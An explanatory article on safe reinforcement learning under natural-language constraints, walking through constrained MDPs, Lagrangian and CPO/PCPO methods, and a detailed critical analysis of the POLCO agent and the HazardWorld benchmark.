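# Safe reinforcement learning with natural-language constraints, before and after foundation models

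## What is a safety constraint in reinforcement learning, and why state it in words?

Safe reinforcement learning with natural-language constraints is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while obeying a rule written in ordinary words. For example, the rule might forbid the program from walking on water after it has walked on grass. At every step, part of the system has to check whether the program is breaking the rule. Around 2020 and 2021, researchers trained small neural networks to do this. Since then they have turned to language models, and models that also handle images, that are already trained on large datasets.

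*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses a benchmark called HazardWorld, which illustrates the basic parts of reinforcement learning. The agent, meaning the program that acts, moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 13 by 13 cells, walls included, and sees the 7 by 7 cells around it. Some cells hold lava, water or grass. Others hold a ball, a box and a key, worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and these points are the reward. The agent chooses its moves with a policy, a function that takes what the agent observes and returns a probability for each move. Here the policy is a neural network. An episode is one run on one map. Over many episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that moves that led to more reward become more likely.

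A safety constraint is a rule, separate from the reward, about what the agent must not do. Under the rule "stay off the lava", each step onto lava has a cost of 1. Any other step, such as one onto water or grass, has a cost of 0 because the rule does not mention it.

### Reward within a budget

The usual formal statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big)\le H$$

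Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. $H$ is the cost budget. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, omits the discount from its evaluation, so $H$ is the number of unsafe steps allowed per episode, which the paper sets at 25 out of 1,000. The examples below also omit the discount.

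The budget applies to an average over episodes, so it is a weaker guarantee than the word "constraint" suggests. With $H = 2$, a policy that avoids lava in nine episodes and walks on it for 20 steps in the tenth is within budget. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reviews the main training methods for CMDPs and notes that all of them constrain an expectation. Stricter formulations limit the probability of a violation or the cost at each state. Yang, Hu and colleagues chose to constrain the average and left zero violations to future work.

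Subtracting a penalty from the reward can also keep the agent off lava, but how large the penalty must be depends on the map and the key. Suppose the key is worth 3 points and fetching it takes two steps on lava. With a penalty of 1 per lava step, the agent still gains a point by crossing, so it crosses. Any penalty above 1.5 would make crossing a net loss. If the key were worth 5 points, though, even a penalty of 2 would leave the agent a point ahead. The designer would therefore have to know the map and the key's value before training starts, whereas a limit on lava steps means the same whatever the key is worth.

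Setting a very high penalty doesn't solve the problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues warn that large negative rewards can destabilize training and leave an agent that refuses to move. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found that a penalty could be too low or too high. They trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the policies violated the safety constraint heavily, and with a coefficient of 5, they never learned to earn any reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) uses the example of a self-driving car to explain the alternative, which is to choose an acceptable collision rate and then adjust the penalty for a collision until the car meets it.

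### Adjusting the price

The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. The policy trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - H)\big)$$

$J_C$ is the average cost per episode in the batch, and $\eta$ is a step size. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the multiplier a learned price of violation. The multiplier rises when the policy's average cost is above the limit and can fall when it is below.

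In the earlier example of the key behind the lava, suppose $H = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda$ starts at 1. The penalty for two lava steps is 2, less than the key's reward of 3, so the agent crosses in every episode and $J_C = 2$. The update gives $\lambda = 1 + 0.5 \times (2 - 0.5) = 1.75$. The penalty for crossing is now 3.5, which exceeds the reward, so the agent leaves the key alone once the policy has adapted. Then $J_C = 0$, and the next update gives $\lambda = 1.75 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.5) = 1.5$. If the agent still stays away, one more update lowers $\lambda$ to 1.25. The penalty is then 2.5, and crossing gives a net gain again.

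This back-and-forth is a known weakness of the method. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced constraint violations during training to the multiplier's oscillation and overshoot. They damped both by making the multiplier's update also depend on the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as widely recognized, even with a single multiplier.

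In the example, the best policy within the budget crosses in one episode out of four, for an average cost of exactly 0.5, but no value of the multiplier makes it the only optimal policy. Below 1.5 the agent should always cross, above 1.5 it never should, and at 1.5 every mixture of the two scores the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in a three-state problem, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two states and as much of the remaining time as possible in the third. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures the right policy, and methods that adjust the multiplier do not in general converge to it either. Under the paper's assumptions, these methods do produce a long run of actions that meets the limits on average, provided that the multiplier keeps changing while the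 agent acts.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, also matters for systems that read written rules. At each update, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the budget. It computes the multiplier from scratch each time, and a theorem bounds how far one exact update can overshoot the budget.

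*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which first takes a step that improves reward and ignores cost, then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the budget. This projection helps training recover when the policy is already over budget and CPO's optimization problem may have no solution.

The best method depends on the test environment. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held the limit more steadily than a multiplier did, but Ray and colleagues found the opposite on 18 harder robot environments. On a scale where an unconstrained agent's excess cost is 1, CPO scored 0.59 and the two multiplier methods scored about 0.02 and 0.03. But the multiplier methods earned only about a quarter and a third of the unconstrained agent's reward, while CPO earned 78%.

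### A formula, a sentence and an automaton

All these algorithms need a value of $c_t$ at every step. In a simulator, hand-written code with access to the simulator's state can compute it, and the result is the ground-truth cost. But someone has to write that code for each rule. Yang, Hu and colleagues give an example of what this involves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{s_t \in \text{lava}\}\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{no } t' < t \text{ with } s_{t'} \in \text{water}\} = 0$$

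The first factor is 1 when the agent is on lava at step $t$. The second is 1 when it has not been on water at any earlier step. Their product, the cost, is therefore 1 whenever the agent is on lava before it has visited water, and the rule allows no such steps. An agent that visits grass, lava, water and lava again has costs of 0, 1, 0 and 0. In English, the rule is "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water".

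The paper gives two reasons for stating the constraint in English. First, writing formal costs takes expertise that the user of a household robot, for example, is unlikely to have. Second, a policy trained under a fixed set of costs doesn't represent the rules separately from the task, so it has to be retrained from scratch for a new task even if the rules stay the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that anyone writing a cost function for avoiding harmful objects must know all the harmful objects in advance.

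The point about expertise is an argument for stating rules in words, but the point about retraining is an argument for keeping the rule separate from the task. That separation doesn't require English, because the policy could be given a numerical code for each rule. Ray and colleagues had already made a similar case for cost functions, arguing that a cost for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building. With words, a person can state a new rule without first agreeing on a code for it.

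Unlike an instruction, a written constraint specifies only what an agent must not do. Given "Stay off the lava," the agent still has to discover for itself that the key is worth more than the ball, and the rule still applies if the next task is to avoid the key. By contrast, a system that follows instructions tries to turn a sentence such as "Fetch the box" more or less directly into behavior.

Constraints can also be written in a formal language, which is a middle option between code and English. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) wrote constraints as regular expressions, which are compact patterns over sequences of symbols, and compiled them into finite automata. Such an automaton has a handful of states and moves between them as symbols arrive. For the lava rule, it could start in a state meaning "no water yet". The symbol for water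 moves it to a state in which lava carries no cost for the rest of the episode, but lava before water moves it to a violation state, with a cost of 1. The policy also receives the automaton's state, which gives it a record of the relevant past. When the next action alone determines whether a violation follows, the system can check that action against the automaton and substitute another.

The automaton detects violations exactly if it receives the right symbols. A translation function must supply them, and for simulated robots the researchers had to design one that reduced hazard distance readings to ten levels. So the method is precise but still needs an expert for every new rule.

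### Three jobs for a system that reads rules

Once a sentence replaces the code, the system takes over work that the programmer used to do. It must understand the sentence, for example that "before" sets an order, or that a remark about special shoes good for five steps on lava means a budget of five. It must recognize the rule's objects and events in the observation, such as which of the 49 visible cells hold lava and whether the agent has already been on water. It must also make the policy obey the rule, which is what the multiplier, CPO and PCPO are for. When an agent walks into lava, any of these steps may have failed, and the episode's total cost does not show which.

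A cost labeler is any model that supplies the cost in place of hand-written code. Many labelers rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text or an image, arranged so that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

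Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the rule "stay off the lava" has the embedding (4, 3) and the description "the agent is on lava" has (3, 4). Their dot product is $4\times3 + 3\times4 = 24$ and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. If "the agent is on grass" has (0, 5), its similarity to the rule is $15/25 = 0.6$. Lou and colleagues convert such a score into a cost, which is 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. In this example, a threshold of 0.8 gives a cost of 1 for lava and 0 for grass, while a threshold of 0.5 would give a cost of 1 for both.

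Precision and recall measure how good the resulting labels are. Precision is the share of flagged steps that break the rule, and recall is the share of violations that the labeler flags. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 50 break the rule, and the labeler flags 60 steps, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/60, or 67%, and its recall is 40/50, or 80%. Accuracy is misleading here because violations are rare. This labeler's accuracy is 97%, but a labeler that never flags anything would reach 95%.

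The 20 false alarms penalize harmless steps, and the 10 misses leave real violations unpenalized. A multiplier working from these labels responds to a total of 60 violations when the true count is 50, and the total doesn't show that a third of the flags are wrong.

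## How did the first systems turn a written rule into a map of forbidden places?

*Guiding Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Structured Language Constraints* (Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the earliest agents trained under written rules. The agent relied on a network that judged one step at a time. Its rules were in structured language, meaning sentences that follow fixed patterns. Like Yang and colleagues after them, Prakash and colleagues wanted to spare people from writing safety into code by hand for each new task.

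The judging network, a constraint checker, takes a rule and the agent's current situation and predicts whether the agent is breaking the rule. It learns from labeled examples. For the rule "do not step on lava", an agent standing on lava would be labeled 1, and an agent standing next to lava would be labeled 0. After training, the checker labels the agent's steps, and each violation becomes a negative reward. Prakash and colleagues, who presented the work at an AI safety workshop in February 2020, found that agents could solve tasks while following the constraints and could carry these skills over to other tasks.

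Lou and colleagues point out that training the checker requires the ground-truth cost, so the system still depends on hand-written code, though at an earlier stage. Turning violations into negative reward also brings back the problem of the key behind the lava, where the right penalty depends on what the agent stands to gain. And the checker gives only a yes or no for the current step, so the policy has to learn which surrounding cells to avoid by collecting penalties.

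Yang and colleagues objected that converting constraints into rewards does not guarantee safety. Their own agent, POLCO (Policy Optimization with Language Constraints), keeps cost separate from reward and gives the policy a prediction for every cell in view. It does not guarantee safety either, because its budget applies to an average and it can misinterpret a rule.

### Sentences with a known meaning

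To train POLCO, the researchers needed sentences whose exact meaning they already knew. They first chose a rule, such as a limit of five visits to lava, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to put it into words. Each worker saw a picture of the grid and was asked to imagine a friend walking through it to collect the ball, the box and the key. For a limit on visits, the researchers explained in the prompt that one type of block causes wear and tear, named the block and the number of visits allowed, and left a space for the worker's answer.

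The rules came in three types:

| Rule type | What the worker had to explain | Example | Grid sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | A dangerous block and how many visits to allow, from 0 to 5 | "Four is the most number of times you can touch water" | 432 |
| Relational | A dangerous block and the minimum distance from it | "Always stay 1 step away from lava" | 262 |
| Sequential | A trigger block, and the block that becomes dangerous after a visit to it | "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." | 290 |

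An undergraduate then removed answers that were off topic or did not make clear what to avoid, such as "good" and "asdf". This left 984 sentences for the grid, averaging about nine words each, with a total vocabulary of 526 words. A robot version of HazardWorld has another 2,381 sentences. The whole dataset cost about $1,500. Each episode combines a randomly chosen sentence with a newly generated map, so the agent sees the same sentence on many layouts.

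The wording in HazardWorld varies far more than the rules. Three blocks and six possible limits give 18 budgetary rules, with an average of 24 sentences for each. There are at most nine sequential rules, because the trigger and the dangerous block are each one of three. Lou and colleagues describe the language in both early systems as structured. For HazardWorld, that description fits the rules better than the sentences, which include remarks about special shoes and the "explosion radius" of grass.

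The sequential prompt also covers only rules in which a visit makes a block dangerous. Yang and colleagues introduce the problem with the opposite kind of rule, which forbids visiting lava before water, so visiting water makes the lava safe.

A rule's type isn't always clear from its wording. "You cannot step on the lava block at all" is a budgetary rule with a limit of zero, while "Waters are dangerous, so do not cross them" is a relational rule, though both put one block off limits. Some sequential sentences name the same block as trigger and danger, so a first step on lava makes all further lava dangerous, which is the same as a budget of one. POLCO doesn't have to classify sentences, because the researchers trained a separate interpreter for each type and knew each sentence's type from the prompt. With a new sentence from a user, someone would have to choose the interpreter first.

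### From the sentence to the cost map

The constraint interpreter has two modules. One predicts the cost map, which has a 1 in each visible cell that holds something the rule covers and a 0 everywhere else. The other predicts the budget. For "at most two steps on lava", the correct outputs are a map of the visible lava and the number 2. Under a budgetary rule, a 1 on the map means that stepping on that cell uses up part of the allowance, not that the cell is forbidden.

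Both modules begin with a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. Each word is first converted into its own list of numbers. Learned gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1, then control how much of the old memory stays and how much of the new word goes in. After the last word, the LSTM outputs a summary of the whole sentence in five numbers. That is little space for a sentence, but for a budgetary rule the map module only has to pick out one of three blocks.

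The map module then combines the sentence with the agent's view. The agent's observation has three numbers for each of the 7 by 7 cells, and the module attaches a copy of the five sentence numbers to every cell, so each cell now has eight. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of learned weights at every position in the grid, so what it learns about lava in one corner also applies in the others. Because each cell has both its own contents and the sentence summary, the layer can learn to respond strongly where the two match. Further layers turn the result into 49 probabilities, one for each cell.

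Suppose the agent can see 49 cells, including two lava cells and three water cells. Given "You can get in lava, but only once", a good interpreter returns probabilities near 1 for the two lava cells and near 0 for the other 47. If the sentence is about water instead, the interpreter should return high probabilities for the three water cells.

The budget module uses only the text, not the view. It has its own LSTM, followed by layers that output a single number. The researchers treated budget prediction as regression, so the raw output may not be a whole number. A sentence that allows two visits might produce 1.9 or 2.3.

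Sequential rules need one more part, because the correct map depends on where the agent has been. Under the rule about water after grass, the map should be empty at the start of the episode, even if water is in view. Once the agent steps on grass, the map should mark the water until the episode ends. POLCO handles this with another LSTM. At each step of the episode, this LSTM receives the output of the convolutional network, updates its memory and produces the map.

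This memory does the same job as the state of the automaton that Quint and colleagues compiled from a formal rule. If the automaton receives the right symbol when the agent touches grass, its state keeps a record of the contact. The LSTM doesn't require anyone to write an automaton, but it has to learn from examples to recognize that grass matters for this sentence, detect a visit, and retain that information for up to 200 steps.

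### Where the minimum distance goes

Relational rules fit this description less well. By the paper's definition, the map marks cells that contain the dangerous block itself, so "stay at least three steps away from water" gives the same map of the water as a rule with a distance of one. The distance must be represented somewhere else, but Yang and colleagues say they set the budget for relational rules to zero, and they don't explain how the number three reaches the policy.

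The map may mark every cell that is too close. If the agent has to stay three steps away, counting only moves up, down, left and right, then a single water cell rules out 13 cells (the water itself, the four cells one step away and the eight cells two steps away). Stepping onto any of them would be a violation, so a budget of zero would make sense. The interpreter's accuracy offers some support for this reading. It got 81% of cells right for relational rules and 96% for budgetary ones, a surprising gap if both tasks amount to finding the named block. However, the interpreter also had fewer relational sentences to learn from, which could explain the gap too.

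Alternatively, the budget module may output the distance. Its average squared error was 0.04 on relational rules and 0.0002 on sequential ones. If the correct output were zero for every rule of both types, the module should have learned both almost perfectly. The larger error would make sense if the correct output varied from one relational rule to the next, but neither this clue nor the earlier one is conclusive.

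### The budget mask

A map and a limit are not enough for a policy to obey "at most two steps on lava". The policy also needs to know how many of those steps the agent has already taken. POLCO supplies this through a second grid, the budget mask. If $m_{ij}$ is the cost map's value in row $i$ and column $j$, $n$ is the number of costly steps so far and $h$ is the predicted budget, the budget mask has the values

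$$b_{ij}=m_{ij}\,(n-h)$$

Take a view of 3 by 3 cells instead of 7 by 7, with the agent in the middle. There is lava in the top left cell, the middle left cell and the bottom middle cell. The rule allows two steps on lava, the interpreter correctly predicts $h=2$, and the agent has not touched lava yet, so $n=0$. The cost map $M_C$ and the budget mask $M_B$ are then

$$M_C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0&0\\-2&0&0\\0&-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

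The $-2$ means that the agent can take two more steps on lava without breaking the rule. The lava appears in different cells as the agent's view moves with it, but the value in those cells depends only on the count of steps on lava. After one step the value is $-1$, and after two it is 0. A third step breaks the rule, and the value becomes $+1$.

After two steps on lava, the allowance is gone and the next step on lava will be a violation. Every cell of the budget mask is then 0, just as it would be if there were no lava in view, so the policy can't detect the lava from the mask alone. It can tell the two situations apart by also using the cost map, which still marks the lava. The same applies from the first step under any rule with a budget of zero.

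Yang and colleagues note that with one rule per episode, the budget mask is only a scaled copy of the cost map. A separate grid would be more useful with several rules at once. For example, if an agent could step on lava twice and on water four times, the lava cells would start at $-2$ and the water cells at $-4$.

The count $n$ also comes from the interpreter's output. At each move, a simple procedure looks up the cell the agent is about to enter and adds one to $n$ if the cost map marks it. An error in the map therefore carries over to the count. If the interpreter marks grass instead of lava, two steps on grass use up the allowance, while steps on lava are not counted.

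### From the two grids to a move

The policy network receives the observation, the cost map and the budget mask as one stack, with five numbers for each of the 49 cells. Convolutional layers and then fully connected ones reduce this stack to a list of five numbers. The network then adds the predicted budget again, as an embedding, because the researchers found that the convolutions could weaken the budget information in the mask. The last layers output a probability for each of the four moves, and the agent samples its move from these probabilities.

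This network has no memory, so the budget mask is its only record of earlier violations. The mask also partly makes up for a mismatch between the sentence and the training objective. "At most two steps" applies to every episode, while the formal budget limits only the average over episodes. Because the mask gives the policy the count for the current episode, the policy can learn to act differently once the allowance is gone, but the objective doesn't require this as long as the average stays within budget.

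With this division of work, the policy network never has to process the sentence. Two differently worded sentences that produce the same map and budget have the same effect on it. This makes the policy's task easier, but the policy can't recover anything the interpreter missed, such as an exception that neither a map nor a number can express.

### Learning to read, then learning to act

Yang and colleagues first trained POLCO's interpreter on labeled examples, because it starts with no knowledge of English and would learn it slowly from rewards and costs. In principle, reinforcement learning could train the interpreter and the policy together, because every part of POLCO is differentiable, so a training algorithm can trace an error at the output back to every weight.

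The training examples came from an agent that moved at random through 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, each paired with a sentence from the training set. This gave up to a million views. For each view, the simulator's code could compute the correct cost map and budget because every sentence came with the block and the number that the worker had been asked to explain.

The map module learns by minimizing the binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from yes-or-no answers:

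$$L=-\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\Big(m_{ij}\log p_{ij}+(1-m_{ij})\log(1-p_{ij})\Big)$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the correct value for a cell and $p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that the value is 1. The training algorithm averages this loss over all the examples. A lava cell that the rule covers contributes $-\log 0.9\approx0.11$ if the module predicts 0.9, but $-\log 0.1\approx2.30$ if it predicts 0.1. A harmless cell with a prediction of 0.9 also contributes 2.30. The formula therefore penalizes missed hazards and false alarms equally, although a miss is usually worse for safety.

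The budget module minimizes the squared error. If the sentence allows two visits and the module predicts 2.5, the error is $0.5^2=0.25$.

The random agent ignores the rules while it gathers this data. On Yang and colleagues' test maps, a random agent averaged 17.8 costly steps per episode under budgetary rules. They wanted the agent to obey its constraints during training as well as afterward, so the data collection is an exception to that goal. Breaking the rules does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot would need its examples from somewhere else, such as a simulation or recordings of safe behavior. Safe recordings would contain few violations of the sequential or budgetary rules.

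In the second stage, the policy learns through PCPO, the method that first improves reward and then moves the policy back within the budget. Each of the 2,500 updates uses a batch of 10,000 steps, or 50 full-length episodes, for a total of 25 million steps, about 25 times as much experience as the interpreter needed. Rewards have a discount factor of 0.99, but costs have a factor of 1, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. The total cost is therefore the number of violating steps, which is what a rule such as "at most two steps on lava" limits.

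In the 2020 version of the paper, the agent obtains the costs in this stage by interacting with the environment, but in the 2021 version, the trained interpreter predicts the costs that PCPO uses. The interpreter's map then both guides the policy's moves and determines their cost. If the interpreter consistently confuses grass with lava, the policy learns to avoid grass, the predicted cost falls to zero, and nothing in the second stage reveals the mistake.

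### Did POLCO need the ground-truth cost?

Lou and colleagues write that POLCO, unlike the system of Prakash and colleagues, "did not require ground-truth cost". This is true of the second stage in the 2021 version. Once the interpreter is ready, the policy can learn and the agent can act without hand-written code to identify which steps are violations.

It is not true of the whole system. Yang and colleagues state that the interpreter needs ground-truth maps for training, and Lou and colleagues mention elsewhere in their paper that the model learns by supervision. The training targets are maps and budgets rather than a cost for each step, but code that can mark every relevant cell for a given rule contains the same knowledge as a cost function. In this respect POLCO is closer to the constraint checker than the comparison suggests, because both learn from answers that someone had to compute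 from the true rule.

Without an interpreter, an expert has to write a cost function for each new rule. With POLCO, the developers write code for each type of rule, with the block and the number as adjustable values, and use it to label the training examples. Users can then state a rule in their own words without anyone writing code for it, but only if the rule belongs to one of the three types and concerns a block from the training data. A rule about ice, or one that forbids lava only while the agent is carrying the key, would need new code, new sentences and a newly trained interpreter.

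Yang and colleagues expected that language models such as BERT, pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, could reduce the need for ground-truth maps. Lou and colleagues object that the interpreter has to make predictions about all the entities in the environment. This takes extra computation, and they expect the predictions to become inaccurate in complex settings.

### A robot without a grid

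The cost map depends on a grid, which the robot version of HazardWorld lacks. That version uses Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated robot tasks, where the robot moves through continuous space. The robot's observation is a list of 109 numbers, so an interpreter has no cells to mark.

In this version, the interpreter predicts which kind of hazard on a fixed list the rule is about. If the list is puddles, pillars and vases, the correct output for a rule against breaking anything fragile is "vases". The policy learns from its 109 numbers where the vases are and how to steer around them. On the grid, the cost map makes this much easier.

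The fixed list makes the interpreter's task simpler but its mistakes more serious. On the grid, the interpreter can get one cell wrong and still mark the rest of the lava correctly, but if it picks "pillars" from the list when the rule is about vases, the policy gets the wrong hazard. It also can't pick a hazard that is missing from the list. A hazard's name doesn't show whether the robot has touched one, so counting violations requires a separate contact signal.

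Yang and colleagues also outlined a way to use the map with camera images. A segmentation method, which divides an image into objects, would draw a box around each object, and the interpreter would fill the box with ones if the rule covered that object. For a robot that sees the world from its own position, they proposed shifting the maps to match its viewpoint. They left both ideas to future work.

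## What did the early experiments show about generalization?

Yang and colleagues split HazardWorld into training and evaluation sets to test whether an agent that had learned to follow written rules on one task would still follow them on another. On the grid, the training set pairs 787 sentences with 10,000 random maps, and the evaluation set pairs 197 other sentences with 5,000 new maps. The robot version has 1,905 sentences for training and 476 for evaluation, also with new layouts.

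The reward changes as well. Collecting the key adds 3 points in training but subtracts 3 in evaluation. An agent that goes on collecting all three objects ends with 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 points, and the best possible score falls from 6 to 3. The robot's new task is closer to its old one because the robot still earns its reward by driving to goals. Each map has four more goals, worth 4 points each, so the maximum rises from 4 to 20.

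The rules behind the sentences don't change. The paper's introduction describes the textual constraints in the two sets as disjoint, which is true of the sentences, but the possible constraints are the same in both. The researchers split the sentences at random. A typical budgetary rule, such as a limit of three steps on lava, has about 24 sentences, so about 19 of them would be in the training set and five in the evaluation set. HazardWorld therefore tests only some of the ways in which a rule or its setting can be new:

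| What is new | Example | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | An unfamiliar sentence for a familiar limit on lava | Yes |
| Task | The key now costs 3 points | Yes |
| Hazard | A rule about ice, after training on lava, water and grass | No |
| Rule type | "Stay off the lava while you are carrying the key" | No |

Workers who had seen the same prompts wrote the sentences in both the training and evaluation sets, including those with new wording, and the undergraduate had removed the unclear ones. Most sentences in the evaluation set are easier for the agent than something a person might say at home, such as "careful around the wet bits."

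### A new task with the old interpreter

For the main test, Yang and colleagues froze the trained interpreter and continued training the policy on the evaluation sentences under the new reward. The simulator's cost function gave no penalties in this phase. The policy needs the extra training because the agent can't learn that the key has become harmful until it picks one up. The test therefore shows whether the interpreter is still useful when the task changes, not whether POLCO can handle a new task without further training.

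The main baseline was an end-to-end network called constraint fusion. It receives the same sentence and view as POLCO and has almost as many weights, but it has no cost map, budget mask or predicted budget. An LSTM processes the sentence, a convolutional network processes the view, and further layers turn the combined result into a move. The researchers trained one copy with PCPO. To show how often an unconstrained agent breaks the rules, they trained another with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which maximizes reward and ignores costs. A third agent moved at random.

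The safety measure is the average cost above the budget:

$$\Delta_C=\max(0,\ J_C-H)$$

With a budget of 2, an average cost of 2.5 gives an excess of 0.5, and an average cost of 1.2 gives an excess of zero.

On the grid, POLCO earned more reward than every other method and had a lower excess for all three rule types. Constraint fusion with PCPO broke the rules more often and usually did not improve its reward. On the robot tasks, POLCO did better in most cases. The agent that ignored costs earned the most reward under budgetary rules with a budget of zero, but its violations were very large. The random robot had few violations because random forces on its motors barely moved it, so a low violation count means little unless reward is also considered.

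Yang and colleagues summarize these results as up to 11 times the reward and 1.8 times fewer violations. A factor of 1.8 is a 44% reduction, so POLCO still had more than half as many violations as its competitor in that comparison. The introduction also applies "up to" to the 1.8 figure, which would make 44% the best case.

The factor of 11 depends heavily on how low constraint fusion's score was. Out of 3 available points, 11 times that score would be a respectable 2.2 if constraint fusion earned 0.2, but a poor 0.55 if it earned 0.05. The paper shows the results as bar charts without printed values, and it describes HazardWorld as "far from being solved", especially where the observations are complex or the task requires planning or memory.

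In the 2020 version of the paper, with the reward unchanged from training, Yang and colleagues reported 76% fewer violations on average and six to seven times the reward. The two versions make different comparisons, though, so the drop from 76% to 44% can't be attributed to the new task alone.

### Was it the separation or the extra lessons?

POLCO separates interpreting constraints from choosing actions, but its interpreter also had the advantage of training on labeled examples. Constraint fusion had to learn what the sentences meant from rewards and costs alone. A fairer test of the separation would first train constraint fusion's sentence network on the same labels.

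Yang and colleagues offer one hint about what such a test might find. They observed, without giving figures, that training the interpreter and the policy at the same time risks optimizing the policy against inaccurate maps and budgets. An agent trained that way still has two separate modules, so the labeled first stage probably accounts for a good part of POLCO's advantage.

The two methods may also have had different sources of costs on the new task. POLCO can keep using the costs its interpreter predicts. Constraint fusion doesn't predict costs, and the paper doesn't say what replaced the simulator's penalties for it. If nothing did, PCPO had no signal for limiting violations, so a poor result would be expected. POLCO would still have a real advantage, since a user with a new task wouldn't have a cost function either. But that advantage would come from supplying costs, and wouldn't show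 that a single network is worse at reading rules.

The researchers also tested the agents on unseen sentences with the original reward, so only the wording and the layouts were new. POLCO had the fewest violations at every budget. Among agents that met the constraints, it also earned the highest reward under relational and sequential rules, though the paper doesn't report this for budgetary rules. Constraint fusion with PCPO stayed within the limits under relational rules, but its reward was relatively low.

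### A word count does almost as well

The 2021 version gives no accuracy figure for the interpreter, but the 2020 version does. Yang and colleagues measured the share of cells that the interpreter marked correctly for test sentences, and compared it with a simple method based on word counts:

| Rule type | Interpreter | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | 96.06% | 95.86% |
| Relational | 81.46% | 65.49% |
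| Sequential | 91.84% | 91.36% |

The simple method counts how often each word occurs in training sentences about each dangerous block. For a new sentence, it then calculates a score for every block:

$$P(\text{lava}\mid\text{sentence})\ \propto\ P(\text{lava})\prod_{w}P(w\mid\text{lava})$$

The product runs over the words $w$ in the sentence. The method also computes this score for water and grass, then picks the block with the highest score. A sentence that mentions only lava will nearly always score highest for lava, so budgetary rules are easy for this method.

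Sequential rules should be hard for this method, because multiplication ignores word order. "Don't walk on water after walking on grass" gets the same scores as "Don't walk on grass after walking on water", so the method must be wrong about at least one of them. Yet it did less than half a percentage point worse than the interpreter. Either the interpreter had learned little about what "after" means, or the measure is too coarse to detect what it had learned.

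Per-cell accuracy is a coarse measure, and recall would be more informative. If 3 of the 49 visible cells hold lava, an interpreter that always returns an empty map gets 46 cells right, or 94%. An accuracy of 96% means about two wrong cells per view, and those two could be most of the visible lava.

Relational rules are the only type for which the interpreter is clearly ahead, and the comparison is also evidence about where POLCO represents the minimum distance. Relational and budgetary sentences both name a single block, so word counts should identify it about equally well in both. The fall from 96% to 65% makes most sense if the correct map for a relational rule includes the cells too close to the block, which a method that only identifies blocks can't mark. On that reading, the interpreter had learned to mark a zone around the hazard. But it could have gained much of its lead by marking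 a zone of typical size every time, without using the number in the sentence.

These figures don't show how many of POLCO's violations come from misread sentences and how many from a policy that fails to act on a correct map. Running the same policy with true maps and then with predicted ones would separate the two causes. Yang and colleagues gave the policy true maps and budgets in one experiment, but only under budgetary rules and for a different purpose.

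### Removing one part at a time

That experiment was an ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. It tested the cost map, the budget mask and the extra copy of the budget that the policy receives. The complete policy did best in every case, averaging 5.12% more reward and 2.22% fewer violations than the reduced versions. Removing the cost map raised excess violations by 66.67%.

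The 66.67% rise reflects a small absolute change, because the complete policy's excess was close to zero. A rise from 0.03 to 0.05 violations per episode would also be 66.67%. The 2020 version shows that the figure applies only to rules with a budget of zero. It also suggests that the other comparisons showed little difference. A 66.67% rise without the map is the same gap as 40% fewer violations with it, and since the average was only 2.22%, few other gaps were probably that large.

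The map would matter most at a budget of zero, because the budget mask is then blank until the first violation, and without the map the policy can't tell whether to avoid lava, water or grass. With a larger budget, the mask itself shows which block the rule is about.

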